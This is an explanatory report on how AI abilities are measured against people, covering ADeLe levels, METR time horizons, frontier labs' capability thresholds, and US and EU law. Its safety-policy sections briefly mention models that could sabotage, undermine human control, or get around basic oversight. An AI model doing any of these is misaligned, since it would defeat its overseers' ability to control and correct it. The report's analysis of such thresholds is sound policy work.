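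The results for the 15 models were also more informative than a ranking. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. The last finding rests on only about 300 questions.

### Predicting success on new questions

If demand levels capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability. They compared these programs with two alternatives that used the question's text. One was a language model given extra training to make the prediction, and the other used averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of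 words).

The first number in each cell below is the probability that the program rates a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong, where guessing would give 0.5. The second is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
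|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84; 1 | 0.84; 4 | 0.81; 3 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81; 2 | 0.79; 8 | 0.74; 5 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75; 4 | 0.69; 12 | 0.48; 11 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the trained language model at identifying which questions a model would get right, but their predicted success rates were more accurate. They also took only four seconds per model to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model. Their advantage grew on unfamiliar benchmarks, which matter most to someone deciding whether to use a model for a new purpose. But for o1, the strongest model, the two methods scored almost the same there, at 0.71 and 0.70.

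This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty for AI models. It doesn't show that every scale is needed, because six of the 19 numbers were enough to predict about as well as all of them. The program was a random forest, which uses only the order of the levels, so it would make the same predictions if level 5 were relabelled level 50. Its accuracy therefore can't show that the steps between levels are equal or that they correspond to anything in a human population.

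### Levels based on the world's population

ADeLe's levels already had a loose connection to people. Zhou and colleagues based the knowledge levels roughly on stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. They estimated that about one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a question at level l, and extended this rule of thumb to the other scales. By this rule, about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question.

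An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how loosely their difficulty levels are connected to human performance. In a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she returns. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children can answer it by about age five.

Romero and colleagues, who include several of ADeLe's creators, want to replace the rule of thumb with a calculation. They define the level of a question as

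L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly under exam conditions, and B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. The levels are easy to calculate when B is 10.

| Share who succeed | Level when B = 10 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

One question in the data comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It says that a man's steps per minute divided by his step length in metres equals 140, and asks how fast Bernard walks if his steps are 0.80 metres long. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he walks about 90 metres a minute. Only 19% of the students in the sample solved it, which would put it at level 0.72 if they represented the world's population. If only 8% of the world's population could solve it, the level would be 1.10.

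A level doesn't translate directly into a percentile for an AI system, even if p is known exactly. If 10,000 people each know one obscure fact that none of the others know, a question about any of these facts is at level 4, because one person in 10,000 can answer it. A model that answers half of the questions has an ability of 4, but it knows 5,000 of the facts and each person knows only one, so it is far above the best person in 10,000. With reasoning problems, the same few people might solve most of the hard questions, and an ability of 4 would then be much closer to their level.

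### A language model in place of the missing people

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started with existing results from five sources and used only questions that don't need a picture.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011, a mathematics and science test | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
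| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Two international samples of about 97,000 and 145,000, with an average age of 25 or 26, and two small student samples | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for language models | 189 residents of the US and UK aged 19 to 78 | 401 |

The researchers then gave language models each question, its answer, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and asked what percentage of the world's population would succeed. They told the models to consider age, schooling, health, forgetting and similar factors. They used five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1, and 27 wordings of each prompt.

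The true success rate for the world is unknown, so they tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the models' average errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, the models' errors were 12 to 16 points, and only two of the five models beat the same assumption, which had an error of 12.9 points. The models' estimates also correlated less strongly with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71) than the subgroups' own rates did (0.83). On PISA, the models' errors were 9 to 11 points.

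Estimating the world's success rate is harder than this test. Each subgroup in the test was part of the whole group whose rate the models had to estimate, so a large subgroup's rate could never be far from the answer. A British health study includes almost none of the world's population, so its rate could be far from the world's.

The models' accuracy also varied by country. On TIMSS, their estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates in a group of countries that included the US, England and Australia. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues attribute this difference to cultural distance from the models' training data. If they are right, the method is least accurate for much of the population it is supposed to represent.

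The models also disagreed about what share of the world's population would answer a question correctly. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates were on average 9 percentage points away from the pupils' actual success rates, while those of the other four models were 43 to 45 points away. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. If one model estimated 50% for a question and another estimated 16%, the question's level would be 0.3 by the first estimate and 0.8 by the second.

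Romero and colleagues compare the choice of reference population to the choice of the metre. Any length would have done as a unit, and once people agree on one, they can measure anything with it. Evaluators could likewise put students, experts and AI systems on a scale based on the world's population, even though that population includes babies and people with dementia. The comparison is a good reply to the complaint that the choice of population is arbitrary. But two language models can assign the same question very different difficulty levels, which doesn't happen when two people measure a table with metre rules.

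### A different base for each ability

If ADeLe's rule of thumb were right, success would become ten times rarer with each level on every scale. Romero and colleagues checked this by plotting the rubric levels against levels calculated from estimated world success rates. The slope m of the best-fitting line gives the base, 10^m, which is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. The last column below shows how many times rarer success becomes between level 1 and level 5, which is the base to the power of four.

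| Scale | Base | Fall in success from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's rule of thumb | 10 | 10,000-fold |
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | About 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670-fold |
| Conceptualisation and learning | 3.2 | About 100-fold |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | About 80-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 9-fold |
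| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | About 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2.5-fold |

For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, and higher-rated questions came out easier. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of examples. They regard bases between 3 and 10 as consistent with the original rule, but that range is wide. With a base of 5.1, the fall over four levels is one-fifteenth of what the rule predicts.

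If these bases are even roughly right, a model's levels in an ADeLe profile aren't comparable across abilities. By the fitted lines, about 2% of the world's population could solve a level-5 question in quantitative reasoning, but only about one person in 3 million could solve a level-5 question in volume.

The bases are uncertain. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality fits badly. Random mistakes in GPT-4o's ratings would put some easy questions among the hard ones and vice versa, which would flatten every line and lower its base. So the low base for reasoning could mean that ADeLe's levels are too close together, or just that the ratings are noisy.

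### Questions that one person in 100,000 can answer

More human data would improve the lower levels much more than the top ones. If one person in 100,000 can solve a problem, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a random sample of 100,000 will solve it. To estimate that success rate with a standard error of about 20% of its value, an evaluator would need around 25 successes, which would take about 2.5 million people. If nobody in a sample the size of ReliabilityBench's solved a problem, up to 1.6% of people might still be able to solve it, so the evaluator could conclude only that it is probably above level 1.8.

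Guessing makes this worse. If only one person in a sample of 100,000 knew the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question, about 25,000 others would guess it correctly, and the evaluator couldn't tell who knew it. The level of such a question cannot rise above about 0.6, however difficult it is, unless people do worse than chance or the evaluator corrects for guessing.

An evaluator could test specialists instead. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has studied a subject at graduate level, 1% of these specialists can solve a certain problem, and nobody else can. The success rate among all adults is one in 100,000, but testing 2,500 specialists would produce about 25 successes. The evaluator would have to know how many specialists there are and be right that nobody else could solve the problem. Both are easier to check than a language model's estimate for the whole world.

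Romero and colleagues measured errors in the language models' estimates in percentage points, so their tests show little about how accurate the estimates are for tasks that few people can do. An error of 3 points hardly matters when 60% of people succeed. But if the true rate is 0.01%, an estimate of 3% is also off by about 3 points, and it gives a level of 1.5 instead of 4.

### Is level 4 twice as demanding as level 2?

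Zhou and colleagues designed their levels as ratio scales, so a question at level 6 should demand twice as much as one at level 3. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so one thing can have twice as much as another. Temperature in Celsius is only an interval scale. Equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on it, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. IQ scores have no true zero either.

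Zhou and colleagues say that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). This conflicts with their curves. If a model had an 88% chance of success at level 2, its log-odds would be 2. Halving them gives 1 at level 4 and 0.5 at level 8, or chances of 73% and 62%. The chance would keep approaching 50% but never reach it, so the model would have no ability score, because Zhou and colleagues define ability as the level at which a model fails half the time.

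Romero and colleagues' formula has a more natural zero, since a question is at level 0 if everyone can answer it. Doubling the level also has a clear meaning. When B is 10, answering a level-4 question is as rare as answering two unrelated level-2 questions, because 1/100 × 1/100 is 1/10,000. This makes the formula a ratio scale of how rare success is among people, but it doesn't follow that a level-4 question requires twice as much ability as a level-2 question.

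The ratios also depend on where the scale starts. Romero and colleagues read ADeLe's original rule as L = 0.5 − log₁₀(p). A question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1.5 under this rule and level 1 under the new one. A question that 1% can answer is at level 2.5 under the original rule and level 2 under the new one. The two questions are one level apart under both rules, but the harder question is 1.67 times as demanding as the easier one under the original rule and twice as demanding under the new one. Until evaluators settle on one starting point, the levels are better treated as an interval scale at most.

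### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. Time is a ratio scale that everyone understands, and timing a task requires only a few people who can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

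The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times recorded during quality checks.

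Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that is equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for people, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. This is the item response model from earlier, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty.

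A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

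In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the lengths of long tasks were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

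On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse at work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

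### How far to trust a time horizon

How long a task takes people is different from how few people can do it. Copying out a long document takes hours, but almost anyone can do it. A grandmaster might solve a chess problem in two minutes that most people couldn't solve however long they tried. ADeLe counts time as only one of its 18 demands, volume, so a time horizon combines several abilities that ADeLe would score separately.

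Equal steps in human time also needn't be equal steps in difficulty for AI, so hours can be a ratio scale for human work without being one for AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

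The human timings are another source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the timings were off by the typical difference between individual people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. But if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

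Horizons at other success rates are less reliable than they look. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon may fall even though it is no worse at short tasks.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticises an earlier version in which only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' horizons, so one or two extra successes could change a horizon a lot. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. A longer horizon could therefore reflect training on these kinds of tasks more than a general ability to do long tasks.

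Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's performance in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so METR's own measurements may be closer to the companies' figures. Some gap is still to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

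## Which AI safety thresholds compare models with people?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety policies describe each threshold in words rather than as a time horizon, a demand level or a percentile. Some thresholds refer to a human job, and others to the help a model gives people, something harmful it could do, or how fast AI is improving.

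METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI still applied it to GPT-6 Astra in September.

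### What the thresholds refer to

| Reference point | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human job | Replaces all of the company's AI researchers and engineers; stands in for a rare weapons specialist | Automates the work of a Google AI research team | Is worth a skilled assistant for every OpenAI researcher; is a superhuman research scientist |
| Help to people | Helps people with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon | Helps groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm with such weapons | Helps a novice create a known threat, or an expert create a new one |
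| A harmful act or outcome | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely | Could undermine human control; could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help |
| Pace of AI progress | Doubles | Accelerates substantially from historical rates | One generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

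None of these thresholds is strictly norm-referenced, because none is defined by a position within a population of people. The job thresholds come closest. Anthropic's applies to models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind's applies to a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at roughly equal cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and automating every team would be much harder.

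Job thresholds are partly criterion-referenced and partly norm-referenced. The model has to do the work, so one that outscored 99% of researchers on a test would still fall short if it couldn't do some essential part of the job. But the standard also depends on a particular group of people, as a percentile does, so it rises if the company hires better researchers. OpenAI limits this problem by using 2024 as a fixed baseline. Its lower threshold for self-improvement is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

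The help thresholds compare what people can do with the model and what they can do without it, so they are criterion-referenced. They don't compare the model itself with people. A model could know more than any expert and still not reach the threshold if novices couldn't follow its advice. The policies don't give a number for how much help is too much; Anthropic writes "significantly help" and OpenAI writes "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

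These comparisons also need a fixed starting point. If a company compared each model only with the tools available at the time, each new model might add a little but never enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI therefore compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines avoid the problem of ageing norms, but they get harder to test against over time because fewer people still work with 2021 tools.

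Thresholds based on a harmful act are the most clearly criterion-referenced. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had earlier said only that it couldn't rule this out. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Whether a model meets this threshold doesn't depend on how many human hackers could do the same.

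### Twice the pace of progress

The pace thresholds resemble norm-referenced scores, except that they compare AI with its own history. Anthropic defines doubling as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would normally make in two. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold increase. A year of doubled progress therefore has to bring about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

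This threshold is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI tools made algorithms improve twice as fast, so that efficiency rose 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, while computing power still grew 3-fold. The total gain would be 27-fold, compared with the normal 9-fold. That equals a year and a half of normal progress (9^1.5 = 27), which falls short of the threshold.

Anthropic also requires that AI's contribution to research be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. In July 2026, it clarified that this excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, the tools could double the pace relative to that slower rate even though the trend only continued at its old rate. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

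OpenAI's equivalent threshold is much higher. It requires a fivefold acceleration, sustained for several months, so that an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. A developer could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's. OpenAI measures acceleration against the rate of progress in 2024, while Anthropic uses both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

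### Harms instead of abilities

All three policies are organised by area of risk rather than by mental ability. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions). Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

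The companies start from possible disasters and work backwards. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimum a model would need to be capable of. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
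- The harm wasn't possible in the same form with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to reverse.

Working memory would fail the first condition, because having a lot of it doesn't lead to any particular disaster. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments will include tests of reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding, but it sets no threshold for any of them. Version 3.1 of its framework came out the day after the company closed its competition for tests of five cognitive faculties, but it doesn't use the list of ten faculties. The framework's closest equivalent to a psychological ability is stealth and situational awareness, for which it sets a lower threshold. This is the ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting the model runs in.

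Abilities still affect the results, because a harmful project needs many of them at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model, says the model shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier one below the threshold for new weapons. An ability profile could help explain such weaknesses, but it wouldn't show which ones prevent a disaster, because that depends on what the project requires.

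### How models compare with virologists

Developers have to turn phrases like "significantly help" into tests, and many of these tests have an expert baseline. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and dozens of virologists with doctoral-level training contributed to it. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess would be right 1 time in 32.

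Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their specialties. The 94% figure is a norm-referenced result with an unusually skilled norm group.

The test was one of several that Anthropic used in May 2025 to assess Claude Opus 4. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people who have basic training, and introduced the stricter safeguards that it calls ASL-3.

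By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with added biology safeguards, and gave only vetted users access to the less restricted version.

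Comparing a model with experts gives indirect evidence of how much it would help novices. For o3's score to matter, a novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get good advice, and then carry out the advice by hand. The virologists' scores don't measure these steps. The expert baseline is more relevant to the threshold for new weapons, which concerns replacing experts. But the experts Anthropic has in mind are perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and beating an average virologist on written questions is far from doing such a specialist's job.

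### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

A controlled trial can directly measure how much AI models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted a series of practical tasks that imitated steps in work with viruses.

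In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. That is only four or five people in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better. The trial found no benefit from AI, but the results are also consistent with AI nearly doubling the completion rate.

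The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The two studies are compatible, because models of that period could answer hard questions better than most virologists without helping beginners much in the laboratory. The trial is better evidence for a threshold about novices because it measures how much models help them, but it is slow and expensive. Its participants used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to how much Mythos 5.1 could help novices. A developer can, by contrast, give a new model the 322 questions before releasing it.

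Developers may also save time by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its biological tests, which helped the company reach the same conclusion about both weapons thresholds without a new trial.

### Can a model replace Anthropic's researchers?

The threshold on automated research compares models with people who work at the company. These people are easy to find, but there is no published sample and no score. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company rely on information about the speed of its own research. A commentary on the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework's dependence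 on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers. Three weeks later, it found that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing them, and Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of progress because of AI.

The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less clearly below the threshold. METR (2026) tested it before its release and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR also judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with answers that can be checked. It based this mainly on a task that involved training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

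Anthropic said in its system card of 9 November that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for investors, the company said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic based the second decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its policy lets it count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed.

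So Anthropic met its threshold for automated research without having a model that could replace its researchers, because the policy requires only one of the two comparisons, with people or with past progress, to be satisfied. Either would be hard for an outsider to check. An expected doubling would be especially hard because the models in question don't exist yet.

Meeting a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. If a model crosses the research threshold and the company removes important details from its public risk report, at least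 one outside reviewer must examine the full report. Under OpenAI's framework, which is stricter on paper, the company will halt development of a model at a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### US state laws

State laws use a threshold that is much easier to check. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number of operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, so a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

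This threshold measures the amount of computation used to train a model, not the model's abilities, so it is neither norm-referenced nor criterion-referenced. A developer can calculate that amount before training starts, and poor test results can't lower it. But the computation needed for a given ability changes over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below the legal threshold.

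California's law uses a compute threshold only to decide which developers it covers. It requires the large ones to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. In practice, each company chooses these capability thresholds itself. GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act.

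The California law's definition of catastrophic risk also compares models with people. One part covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The law doesn't specify which experts set that level or how to test for it. Another part covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This second comparison is about the legal status of conduct, so it doesn't require measuring human ability.

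### A wait for much stronger models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent unrestrained AI self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, for its own new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

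A law like this would need a scale for comparing models with each other, but it wouldn't need to compare them with people. Regulators could use a general index such as Epoch AI's, or time horizons, which are measured in human working time but would still let the law compare one model with another.

A law that required a wait for "much stronger" models would have to specify which earlier model to compare them with. Suppose "much stronger" means a time horizon at least twice as long, and a developer builds three models in a row with horizons of 20, 30 and 45 hours. Each horizon is 1.5 times as long as the last, so if the law compared each model with its predecessor, neither of the newer two would have to wait. If it compared them with the last model that had completed a wait, and that was the 20-hour model, the 45-hour model would have to wait because its horizon is 2.25 times as long.

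Measurement error could also decide whether one model's time horizon is judged to be twice as long as another's. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the bottom, which is far too wide to establish such a difference. METR has since added longer tasks, but a developer and a regulator could still reach different conclusions from the same results.

The choice of tasks also matters, because models do better at tasks with checkable answers than at work that requires judgement. Mythos 5.2 might count as much stronger than Fable 5.1 on a scale made up of coding and mathematics, but perhaps not on one that gave equal weight to research judgement. A rule meant to slow down AI that builds AI should probably use a scale that emphasises the abilities AI research depends on, including judgement, which current tests measure least well.

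## How would ability scales decide which models EU law covers?

California and New York use training computation to decide which models their laws cover. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses it, but only as a stand-in for what a model can do. Two studies for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, propose measuring capabilities more directly, one with ability scales and the other with benchmark scores.

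### Two definitions of capability

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its generality, requiring that it be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model has to do them. As a rough test, one of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from large amounts of data without human labels. Companies that provide general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

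Providers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties as notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. A model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

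This second definition is norm-referenced, with other AI models as the norm group. It resembles a rule that admits any pupil who does as well as the best in the country, regardless of how much the best pupils know. The definition of a general-purpose model is closer to criterion-referenced, because whether a model does a task competently doesn't depend on what other models can do. Neither definition mentions people, although a regulator might well use human performance to decide what "competently" means.

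Article 3 also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or when to compare them. The European Commission takes it to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the group can change as AI improves.

### Computation as a stand-in

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Recital 111 calls computation one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act came into force. It also says that the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can make both changes, but in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, Article 51 still used 10^25 and named no benchmark.

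Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow arguments based on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Ability scores could therefore help a provider remove a large model from the category, or help the Commission add a small one. But the guidelines offer only indicative criteria and no complete method, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

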